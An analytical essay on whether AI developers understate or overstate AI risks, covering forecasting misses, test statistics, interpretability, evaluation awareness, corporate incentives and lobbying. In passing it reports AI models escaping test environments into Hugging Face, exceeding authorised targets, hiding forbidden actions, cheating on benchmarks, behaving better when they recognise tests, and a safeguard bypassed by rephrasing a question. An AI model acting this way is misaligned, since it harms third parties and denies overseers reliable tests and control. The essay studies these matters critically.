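Forecasters have more often expected too little progress than too much. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports forecasts from a panel that includes AI scientists and industry leaders. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

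The other forecasts in the table come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, and *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, which measures how hard a problem a model can solve without writing down any reasoning. Superforecasters are people who have predicted unusually well in the past.

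| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on hard programming problems in 2026 | 14% | 33% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Superforecasters gave it a 2.3% chance | AI systems achieved it in July 2025 |
| Best score on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, in 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| Best score on simple computer tasks in 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
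| Best score on very hard mathematics problems in 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Length of problem (in human working time) that a model can solve without written reasoning | Over 7 minutes by 2028 | Probably 15–40 minutes in 2026 |

The gap between the forecast of 14% and the score of 33% looks less dramatic when counted in problems. A comment under the post points out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems in total. The forecast amounted to about two problems. Three more correct answers are a real improvement, but on such a small test they move the score by 20 points.

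The olympiad result doesn't prove that the superforecasters were careless, since events with a 2.3% chance should happen about one time in 43. But they also gave probabilities below 10% to the scores that AI reached on two other tests, MMLU and the mathematics test MATH. Repeated misses in the same direction are better evidence of bias than the olympiad result alone.

Forecasts of AI progress can be good on average and still be badly wrong about a dangerous capability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that its forecasters' median predictions for 2025 were mostly good, and almost exactly right about very hard mathematics. Their biggest miss was on hacking, the forecast most relevant to public safety.

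Developers have both overestimated and underestimated what AI can do. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, but by that September this was not true of the software industry as a whole. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice president announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős. The mathematician who runs a website about the problems replied that the model had only found solutions other people had already published. In July 2026, however, OpenAI underestimated its own agents when it ran them in a test environment that it thought would contain them, and they broke into Hugging Face. A company that only wanted to hype its products, or only to reassure the public, would be less likely to make both kinds of mistake.

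Testers also have too few long tasks to measure the newest models precisely. METR summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, relaying a report by The Decoder, gives an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of "at least 16 hours". Only five of METR's 228 tasks take people that long, so the 95% confidence interval ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. If horizons double every four months, that interval spans almost 11 months of progress. In June 2026 METR could not give a robust figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Metavert connects this to the model's cheating.

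A developer that says "independent testers found a horizon of at least 16 hours" would be telling the truth, but readers could easily mistake 16 hours for an estimate when it is closer to the longest horizon the test can measure.

### How quickly a true statement goes out of date

Old tests can mislead even if they were accurate. Suppose that time horizons double every four months, and a company official describes the state of AI in July using tests from January. Six months is one and a half doublings, so the best models' horizon has grown by a factor of

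2^(6/4) ≈ 2.8.

If the best model could handle ten-hour tasks in January, the best one in July can handle tasks of about 28 hours. By this measure, the best model at the time the official speaks is about 2.8 times as capable as the one he is describing. The factor would be 1.8 with a doubling time of seven months, and 4 with a doubling time of three months.

The January results still describe the January model fairly if nobody has given it new tools or further training, but it is a mistake to use them to describe "today's AI". The factor also applies to the length of tasks, not to danger, which could have risen by more or less. Safeguards improve as well, so an old warning can overstate a risk that the company has since reduced.

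Delays of this size are normal. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements may appear some time after a model's release, and that METR may skip some models. When METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, and some of the others were no longer publicly available (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). These estimates cover public models, so a company's newest internal model may be further ahead.

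### What researchers can see inside a model

If developers could read a model's abilities and aims directly from its parameters, they would depend much less on tests and forecasts. Interpretability research tries to make this possible. A training process adjusts a model's billions of parameters until the model predicts well. Engineers don't write the model's rules themselves, and the parameters are numbers with no labels.

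Researchers look for features, which are patterns of activity that seem to correspond to a concept, such as a bridge or an insult. They can check a feature by strengthening it and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in one of its mid-sized models, and that even a small model might contain a billion or more. If so, researchers had found about 3% of them at most.

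Given these numbers, interpretability is much better at confirming a problem than at ruling one out. If researchers find a feature for deceiving the user and show that it drives the model's answers, they have strong evidence of a problem, but if they search 3% of the features and find nothing, they learn little about the other 97%. Finding a deception feature also doesn't show how the model will use it, because a model needs some concept of deception to summarise *Othello*.

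Amodei did report progress. In one exercise, a team at Anthropic gave a model a hidden flaw and asked other teams to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. Amodei wanted these tools to detect most problems reliably by 2027. But the teams in that exercise knew there was a flaw to find, which is a great advantage.

By 2026 Anthropic was using interpretability to help assess new models. In April it reported rare cases in which early versions of Claude Mythos Preview had done something forbidden and then tried to hide it. Features associated with concealment were active at the time, even where the model's written reasoning left its intentions unclear. This was a useful check on behaviour the testers had already noticed, but it doesn't show that the tools would have found the behaviour on their own.

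*From Approximation to Emergence* gives simple examples of known mechanisms. For example, induction heads are small parts of a network that help it continue a repeated pattern, and other circuits do modular arithmetic, the kind people use to add hours on a clock. Nobody has mapped what happens inside a frontier model when it plans a cyberattack.

A developer can therefore truthfully say that it looked inside a model and found signs of a particular problem, but it cannot yet truthfully say that such an inspection showed the model has no problems.

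### Models that recognise a test

Most safety evidence still comes from watching what models do in tests. That evidence is weaker if a model can tell a test from real work, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, because the model may behave differently when it knows it is being tested.

In one experimental training run, the rate at which a model recognised that it was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. Recognising a test doesn't mean that a model will behave differently, and some test questions are so artificial that noticing just shows competence. But in 2025 researchers at Anthropic found patterns inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that seemed to represent the idea of being tested. When they suppressed some of these patterns, the model misbehaved somewhat more often, so at least some of its good behaviour in the tests seems to have depended on recognising that it was being tested.

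Overseers often detect that a model has recognized a test by reading its written reasoning, where it may remark that a scenario looks fake. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor. This is an awkward disclosure about its flagship model, and it counts against the idea that OpenAI reports only good news. The difficulty in monitoring also makes later test results harder to interpret. If the next model mentions being tested half as often, it may have noticed half as many tests, or it may have noticed just as many and written less about them.

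Models can also do more thinking without writing anything down. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a rough estimate of 15–40 minutes for Astra. Its team had used data up to April 2026 to forecast that models would reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade, so the estimate suggests that this may have happened about three years early. The UK's AI Security Institute got a similar estimate, 30 minutes, on mathematics alone.

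The estimate is shaky because Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 tests, and the team had to add imaginary harder tests to get a figure. The tests are also puzzles and exercises, so they don't show that Astra could plan a deception without writing out its reasoning. But written reasoning is a good safeguard only if a model has to write to do something complicated, and Astra apparently has to write less than its predecessors did.

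### What no failures in 300 tests can prove

If a company tests a model 300 times for one kind of dangerous behaviour and never sees it, the company can truthfully say "We found no failures". But readers will probably take that to mean that failures don't happen, which the tests can't show.

If the true failure rate is f and the tests are independent, the chance of 300 clean tests in a row is (1 − f)³⁰⁰. For a rate of 1%, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. Because that is just under 5%, statisticians say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. With no failures in n tests, the limit is roughly 3/n. But 300 clean tests don't rule out a rate of 0.5%, since a model that fails that often would pass all of them about 22% of the time.

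A failure rate just under 1% may be tolerable for spelling mistakes, but it could mean almost 10,000 failures if customers give the model a million tasks. To bring the upper limit on the failure rate down to one in a million, the company would need about three million tests without a failure.

The calculation works only if the tests resemble real use. Suppose the model recognises 20.6% of the 300 tests, or 62, as tests and behaves well in them for that reason. Only the other 238 measure its ordinary behaviour, and the limit rises from 1% to about 1.3%. That increase is small, but the model is most likely to recognise the tests that look most dangerous. If all the weapons scenarios are among the 62, the company has learned nothing about how the model responds to a real request for a weapon.

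After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test of whether a model with a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%.

Even a few runs would support the comparison. A model that fails 48% of the time would pass ten tests in a row only about once in 700 attempts, so Astra almost certainly does better than Sol on this test. Showing that Astra's failure rate is close to zero would take many more runs. After 50 clean runs the true rate could still be almost 6%, and after 3,000 it could be 0.1%. The result also doesn't show how Astra behaves in a different kind of test, or whether it recognised this one as a test.

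### Ignorance, honest error and understatement

Three companies might each announce in March that their model "cannot carry out a cyberattack on its own", and outside researchers might then show in June that all three models can.

The first company had never tested for it. Its staff believed what they wrote, but they claimed knowledge they didn't have. The truthful statement would have been "we have not tested this". The second company had seen no successful attacks in 300 realistic tests. Its claim was wrong but honest, and its only fault was writing "cannot" when it meant "did not". The third company was the only one that understated what it knew. It had seen four successful attacks in 300 tests, put them down to luck, and left them out.

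All three announcements use the same words, so readers need the test records and their dates to tell them apart. A later capability surprise doesn't prove that anyone hid anything. But sincere belief doesn't fully excuse a company that avoids a test for fear of the result, because it is closer to the third company than to the first.

The second company could have protected itself and its readers by saying more about its evidence. An honest announcement might read as follows:

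> Between 3 and 10 March, this model attempted 300 attacks on copies of real company networks and completed none. If the tests resemble real attacks, its success rate is probably below 1%. It showed signs of recognising 62 of the tests. We did not test it working with a skilled human, and these results do not cover our newer internal models.

This is longer and less comforting than "cannot", but it would still have been true in June. Critics can also use it to see which gaps to examine.

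Developers can also express uncertainty in ways that overstate risk. "We cannot rule out that this model could cause a catastrophe" is true of almost any new system, and it makes a product sound powerful while the speaker risks nothing by saying it. A company that makes this statement should also give its best estimate of the risk, the highest figure it considers plausible, and the evidence that would change its mind. A company that rates the risk "low" should do the same.

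## Which incentives lead companies to understate or overstate the risks?

Developers can misjudge a risk honestly, but they also gain or lose by how they describe it. The same warning may put off a customer and impress an investor. These incentives can distort a company's statements without anyone lying. If a press officer cuts an adjective, a lawyer deletes a percentage and a manager picks the more reassuring of two tests, the public gets a milder account than any of them intended. Documented cases matter more than theory, because a motive doesn't prove that anyone acted on it.

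### Pressures to say less

Competition discourages companies from admitting some risks. If a company has promised to stop once a model becomes too dangerous, admitting that it has reached that point means letting rivals overtake it. Anthropic made such a promise in 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

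Anthropic dropped the pledge on 24 February 2026. It told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that an executive told TIME unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

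In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons for its new policy. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models tend to arrive before such studies finish. Anthropic also said that one company might not be able to build some of the strictest safeguards alone. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also replaces some hard commitments with public goals that Anthropic grades itself on, and requires a risk report every three to six months.

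The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic went back on a commitment not to move ahead when doing so would be dangerous. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change by an Anthropic insider, replies that the policy had always warned that key commitments might be dropped if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. It concedes that people could easily have thought the promise was binding.

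The old pledge gave Anthropic a motive to judge that a model was just below the threshold, because that let it avoid a pause. Anthropic says that in doubtful cases it treated the model as over the threshold and added the safeguards. Without the pledge that motive is weaker, so the company could become franker about danger while letting that danger constrain it less.

The early evidence on frankness is mixed. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on AI systems that automate research. The reviewers did not think the report "adequately supports its conclusion", partly because a survey on how people used the model provided little evidence about the overall risk. By October, Mowshowitz was describing METR as critical of the method behind Anthropic's risk reporting but in agreement that the risk was low.

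The need for revenue is a more familiar pressure to understate risk. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* explains that Anthropic's customers mostly pay for what they use, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. The company expects to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month for computing power from December 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Its revenue for the first half of the year was $16.3 billion, or about $2.7 billion a month. Revenue has been growing fast, but if worried customers cut back, Anthropic would still owe SpaceX the same amount.

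Anthropic used reassuring wording in its letter to Congress about its models' break-ins, writing that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a list of nine criticisms by Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, that includes the letter. Anthropic later walked back the statement, and Amodei has accepted that the company could have handled it better.

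The misconfiguration was real, since somebody had left the tests connected to the internet. That explains how the model got access, but not why it misused it. Anthropic blamed the part of the failure that was easiest to fix, and this explanation was also the least likely to alarm customers and the people about to buy its shares. It is not known whether those considerations shaped the letter. Anthropic's staff may simply have believed the explanation they gave.

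**Legal liability** works differently because a company can increase its legal exposure either by disclosing a risk or by staying silent about it. Someone who sues for negligence generally has to show that the company could have foreseen the harm, and the company's own warnings help to prove this. Florida has used Altman's 2015 blog post against him in this way. But a manufacturer that says nothing about a known danger can be liable for failing to warn, and shareholders can sue over omissions from a prospectus.

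A cautious lawyer will prefer general warnings to specific ones, because specific ones are more useful to people suing the company. If a chatbot harmed someone, the statement "Advanced AI could be catastrophic" would be nearly useless to the family, but a hypothetical disclosure such as "In our tests, this chatbot encouraged self-harm in 2% of long conversations" could decide their case. Anthropic's prospectus fits this pattern, since it never names Claude when it warns of existential risk.

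Investigators may also read what the companies write. The Federal Trade Commission has sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil demands for information about safety incidents, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). OpenAI has lobbied for antitrust protection when competitors share information, which suggests it thinks the law discourages developers from warning one another. No public document shows a developer's lawyer removing a warning, so it remains an inference that liability affects how companies word their statements.

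The evidence on recruitment is thinner still. Developers compete for a small pool of researchers, and an executive who agrees with a colleague's worst fears gives that colleague a reason to leave. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* recounts that Amodei left OpenAI in 2021 with six other employees to start Anthropic. They built one of OpenAI's strongest competitors. Their departure shows why OpenAI might want to reassure its staff, but not that it misled them. Frank talk about danger can also attract people. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on aligning superintelligence, joined Anthropic within weeks of resigning in 2024.

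The most visible penalty for warning about AI risks is political. In May 2025 the Trump administration wanted a ban on state AI laws, and Anthropic was lobbying Congress against it. Albergotti (2025) reported in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* that White House staff had come to see the company as an obstacle, and that Amodei's prediction of heavy losses of entry-level office jobs had also annoyed them. Early in 2026 the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic after a dispute over the military use of Claude.

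In June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company took both offline. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) relays media reports that researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, got information about software vulnerabilities out of Fable by rephrasing a question, then took the result to the White House. Anthropic called the flaw minor and said that rival models could find the same vulnerabilities without any trick. With its best products offline, the company had an obvious incentive to play down the flaw, but dozens of security executives signed a letter that largely agreed with it.

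After an episode like this, any developer might hesitate to publish an unflattering test result, because an official could treat it as grounds for a ban. David Linthicum, a cloud-computing analyst, told Roytburg that this kind of government action has a "chilling effect" on research. But Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Amodei still called for a slowdown in September, and that Trump dismissed the fears as "a hoax".

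A company that wanted to please the public had more reason to sound worried about AI in November than in January. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* reports that in exit polls from that month's midterm elections, 56% of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their choice. Some of them were probably thinking of electricity bills.

### Pressures to say more

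Warning that a product might end the world also implies that the product is powerful. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors made this argument in March 2023 in their response to the open letter that asked for a pause. They wrote that talk of utopia or apocalypse inflates what automated systems can do and distracts people from existing harms, such as the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power. One of the co-authors, Margaret Mitchell, criticised Hinton soon afterwards for "skipping over" discrimination, hate speech and fake pornography to worry about something more distant, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune.

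Aidan Gomez co-invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and now runs the AI developer Cohere. In the same story, he complained that the fearmongering was "detached from the reality" of what the models could do, and he thought it harmed practical efforts to make policy. Gomez sells AI to businesses that might be put off by talk of catastrophe, so he too had an interest in playing down the risks, although Hinton was one of his investors.

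OpenAI's release of GPT-2 is the standard example of a warning that worked as publicity. In February 2019 the company announced that it would hold back the full model because people might misuse it to produce deceptive text. The decision attracted far more attention than a routine release would have. In November OpenAI published the full model and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 was weak by today's standards, but OpenAI had described the delay as an experiment in responsible disclosure, and the lack of strong evidence of misuse doesn't mean the warning was a lie.

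Warnings may also attract investors, who can take the claim that AI could replace or destroy us as a sign of how large the market is. Mint describes how Anthropic presented its share sale to investors as a step towards reducing AI's risks. Warnings can also help one company compete with another. Amodei told Fortune that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, and that the same qualities are necessary to avoid disaster, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). If he is right, warnings about uncontrollable AI also give businesses a reason to buy Claude.

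Some people in Silicon Valley say that Amodei exaggerates the risks to help Anthropic's reputation and business. When CBS News put a similar criticism to him in 2025, he replied that "some of the things just can be verified now", while others depend on the future. That distinction is sensible because outsiders can check a report of a break-in, and a warning that helps a company's business may still be accurate. They can't check an estimate such as a 25% chance of catastrophe, so a company that exaggerates is least likely to be caught there.

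The most serious version of the charge is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, told the Australian Financial Review in October 2023 that some large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction to avoid competing with open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. That same month, Yann LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of lobbying for regulatory capture. Ng invested in AI start-ups and LeCun worked for Meta, which was giving its models away, so strict rules would have hurt both men's interests.

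In many industries, regulation burdens small companies more than large ones. Suppose that complying with a new law costs every AI developer $10 million a year. That is about 0.03% of sales for a company with Anthropic's revenue, which was at least $32 billion a year at the rate of the first half of 2026. For a start-up with sales of $20 million, it is half. Rules that make developers responsible for everything later users do with a model would be harder still on open-source developers, because they can't recall a model once others have copied it.

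The theory that developers overstate risks to win laws that crush start-ups doesn't fit very well with the laws they have supported. Anthropic backed California's SB 53, which requires developers to publish safety policies and report incidents within 15 days. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* notes that the rules apply only to companies with highly capable models, to keep the burden off smaller ones. A law meant to crush start-ups would not exempt them. In 2024, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a stricter California bill, SB 1047.

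A bill that Anthropic drafted in 2026 is better evidence of self-interest. It would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to block the model, and no other agency could intervene, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

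The draft would also override some state laws. In June Anthropic had written that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate". Mowshowitz, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, concluded that the company was more afraid of a government that enforced rules against it than of one too weak to enforce rules against everyone. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI found the draft "pretty reasonable", though weaker in important ways than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before the House. He also pointed out that a company might want to limit emergency powers if it didn't trust the president to use them responsibly. That concern has some basis, since Anthropic had lost its best products for nearly three weeks that summer.

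Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, responded that the draft left out some of what the company wanted and that Anthropic would revise the language on state law. Mowshowitz was not satisfied with this reply, which he quotes at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

If the draft is regulatory capture, it differs from the kind Ng described, because a mild national law that displaces stricter state laws would help small developers as well as large ones. Fear of catastrophe would win votes for the law, and its high threshold would keep the government out of most of what Anthropic does.

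### Is fear good for business?

The richest technology companies mostly don't try to frighten people about AI, though one would expect them to do it most if fear sold the product. Huang and Zuckerberg have dismissed the danger, and in 2018 Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the fear of an AI overlord overhyped. This is good evidence against the idea that the whole industry invented extinction risk. It is weaker evidence against the narrower claim that OpenAI and Anthropic overstate the risk, because a young company that needs billions of dollars has more to gain from alarming people than Amazon does.

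Altman wrote about extinction ten months before he co-founded OpenAI, and Amodei did so about four years before Anthropic existed. They may have found the belief useful later, but they can hardly have invented it for a share sale. Jacob Coxon's decision to give up his unvested Anthropic shares also shows that some staff are sincere. It doesn't show how the marketing department uses their sincerity, because a company can employ people who are truly afraid and still notice that their fear attracts press coverage.

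In his reply to Calvin, which Mowshowitz reprinted, Amodei argued that Anthropic had acted on its beliefs even when doing so hurt it commercially. The safety measures he listed from the past year included supporting SB 53 when regulation was unpopular, blocking many questions about biology, delaying Mythos, refusing customers owned by Chinese companies, and the quarrel with the Pentagon. Calvin had cited, among other things, deals for $500 billion of computing power and the weakened scaling policy. Amodei called the deals ordinary business and defended the new policy as necessary flexibility.

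Mowshowitz agrees that the sacrifices were substantial but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make them in several cases. The sacrifices also differ as evidence, because delaying Mythos could also have helped advertise it, while turning away Chinese customers and irritating legitimate biologists are much harder to explain as marketing.

### Why did OpenAI stop training?

Economists call an action a costly signal if it would be worth the price only to someone who means it. Let C be the cost of a pause to the company, B the benefit to its reputation, and S the value it places on the harm it avoids. A company that cares about the harm pauses if B + S > C. A company that cares only about its reputation pauses if B > C. The pause therefore reveals concern only if

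B < C < B + S.

If C is $4 billion, B is $1 billion and S is $5 billion, only the concerned company pauses. If public anger then raises B to $6 billion, both companies pause, so pausing no longer distinguishes the concerned company from the other.

Anthropic's delay to its next model shows how hard this is to apply. Six weeks of the SpaceX computing power would cost about $4.3 billion at the full rate, though Anthropic could have offset some of that by using idle machines to serve customers. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, which for a company worth $1 trillion is a gain of $159 billion. Anthropic couldn't have counted on that rise, and other news may have contributed to it, but investors didn't treat the delay as a disaster.

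After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. After the incident of 20 September, it announced a much wider pause for its most capable models, covering training, testing and other work in which they used tools. In late September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

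Three motives could explain these decisions. OpenAI may have feared what its models would try to do, which is a safety problem. It may have found that it couldn't contain them, which is a security problem with a more conventional solution. Or it may have wanted to look responsible to regulators, senators and future shareholders.

Security seems the best explanation for the training pauses. They followed escapes, and OpenAI described the September pause in terms of tool use, without which a model has few ways to reach other people's computers. The summer pause was also short, which fits a repair to a test environment. A company that had lost confidence in its whole method of training models would probably need longer than two weeks.

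If GPT-6.1 Astra's problem was that it went beyond its instructions, however, stronger containment wouldn't fix it, so safety is a more likely reason for shelving it. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to be cautious, because customers don't want an agent that attacks strangers on their behalf, and OpenAI would have faced lawsuits over such attacks. The decision therefore doesn't show that OpenAI would hold back a model that was dangerous to the public but satisfactory to its customers.

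Public relations may explain some of the timing and the wording. It explains less well why OpenAI would give up a product launch while preparing to sell shares, unless it thought another break-in would do it more harm.

### What each theory predicts

A company that understates risk is more worried than it admits, so its actions should show more concern than its statements do. The reverse should hold for a company that overstates risk.

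| | If companies understate | If companies overstate | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording by audience | Calmer to customers and investors than among colleagues | More alarming to investors and legislators than among colleagues | Coxon reports calmer public wording; Anthropic's prospectus is milder than its leaders' interviews |
| Spending | More on safety than their public words would justify | Little on safety compared with their warnings | About 6% of Anthropic's research computing in one week |
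| Releases | They hold models back and play down the reason | They advertise the danger, then release the model | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra; it released GPT-2 nine months after its warning |
| Binding law | They oppose it and call the danger manageable | They support rules that hurt rivals more than themselves | OpenAI's president funds opponents of strict rules; Anthropic supports some laws and drafted a mild one |

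The wording of companies' statements suggests that they understate the risks, but nobody has produced a private and a public statement from the same executive to compare. Releases provide evidence of both understatement and overstatement, even within OpenAI.

Anthropic measured how it divided the computing power it used for AI research during one week in July 2026, and found that about 6% went to safety work. For research done by AI itself, the share was about 12%. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that the company called these figures conservative, because it had counted anything that advanced safety and capability equally as capability work. If, for instance, 20% of the computing had served both purposes and half of that were counted as safety, the 6% would become 16%.

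Computing power is also an imperfect measure of effort, because some safety research depends more on people than on chips, as Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes. And a single week that the company chose may not be typical.

Even so, 6% looks small next to Amodei's statement that the odds of disaster could exceed 10% if the world takes the wrong path. The gap may suggest that companies overstate the risk, but a frightened company in a race might spend its computing power the same way. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would expect its numbers to shift if developers coordinated on a slower pace. Promises are no better than these percentages as a guide to what companies believe. OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023 to aligning superintelligence,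 then disbanded the team responsible for that work within a year.

Lobbying records provide limited evidence about binding law. OpenAI spent $2.22 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026 and Anthropic spent $3.53 million, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). Infobae reports that they spent $1.53 million and $2.11 million respectively in the third quarter, a record for each company, which brings their nine-month totals to about $3.8 million and $5.6 million. Google regularly spends more than $3 million in a quarter, according to UA.News's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*.

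Anthropic's lobbying filings list subjects ranging from children's safety online to the electricity costs of data centres. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) warns that listing a subject doesn't show whether a company supported or opposed a bill. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a critic of the industry, told the Financial Times that the lobbying was as much about deterring regulation as about winning government support.

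Election spending is larger than lobbying spending and easier to interpret. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), has $125 million from donors who include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First Action, which supports candidates who want more oversight of AI, has raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Anthropic's $40 million is about seven times what it spent on federal lobbying in those nine months. Meta announced another $65 million for state races, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026).

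*OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that OpenAI's executives call for federal safety rules, while Leading the Future, a group funded by its president, Greg Brockman, opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". OpenAI says that Brockman and his wife gave their $25 million in a personal capacity, and they reportedly backed out of giving another $25 million in September. The group's affiliate spent over $8 million against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had backed AI regulation, and he lost. Calling for federal rules and funding this group aren't strictly contradictory, since someone can want one national law and also want it to be light. But a company that exaggerated danger to obtain strict rules would be unlikely to have a president who paid to defeat the people proposing them.

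Anthropic's record fits neither theory neatly. It has funded candidates who want oversight and supported state laws that bind it. In June, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that transparency was no longer enough and that governments should do more. The company's October draft asked for more than transparency but left the government few occasions to act.

### How one company can do both

Commercial and legal pressures encourage AI companies to speak freely about distant dangers and carefully about present ones. Talking about a future superintelligence makes the speaker look far-sighted and carries little risk, because nobody can sue over a system that doesn't exist, no customer cancels a subscription because of it, and no particular company is to blame for it. A fault in a current chatbot, however, can be tied to a specific product and date, and perhaps to a victim.

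Suppose a chief executive privately puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 5% but tells a conference that it is 15%. The same week, his company describes harmful answers from its chatbot as "rare". They occur in one in 1,000 conversations, and people hold 100 million conversations with the chatbot every day, so it gives 100,000 harmful answers a day. He has overstated the risk of catastrophe and understated the risk of harmful answers, so if a reporter asks whether he exaggerates "the risks of AI", either yes or no would be misleading.

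Anthropic's draft bill has a similar slant. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) points out that the government could not use it to stop a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people, and that fraud would not count. Mitchell and her co-authors accuse the industry of neglecting these kinds of harm. The omission may reflect a sincere view that courts and older laws can deal with smaller harms. Cimino says the draft preserves state liability law for such cases.

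Investigators can more easily show that a company has understated present harms than that it has overstated the risk of catastrophe. They can count harmful answers, but nobody knows the true chance of a catastrophe, so nobody can show that a leader has inflated it. The reverse pattern can also occur. If Coxon is right, executives tone down the distant danger, and the survey in which AI workers said their companies overstated what their products could do suggests that some salespeople exaggerate current capabilities.

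Altman and Amodei became more outspoken about loss of control after the break-ins of 2026 had made it a present danger, with victims, investigators and possible lawsuits. This suggests that leaders had not spoken about the risk only because it was remote and safe to discuss, though by then speaking out was also winning them public approval. Anthropic was more guarded in its letter to Congress, where it had to explain what its own models had done.

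## How can the public learn what insiders know?

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and never to mention that they had made the promise. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who quit that year, refused and put nearly $2 million at risk (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). Sam Altman wrote that he had not known about the threat to people's shares and that OpenAI had never carried it out. Vox then published company documents, some of which he had signed, that gave OpenAI the power to take the shares back. Soon afterwards the company dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promises.

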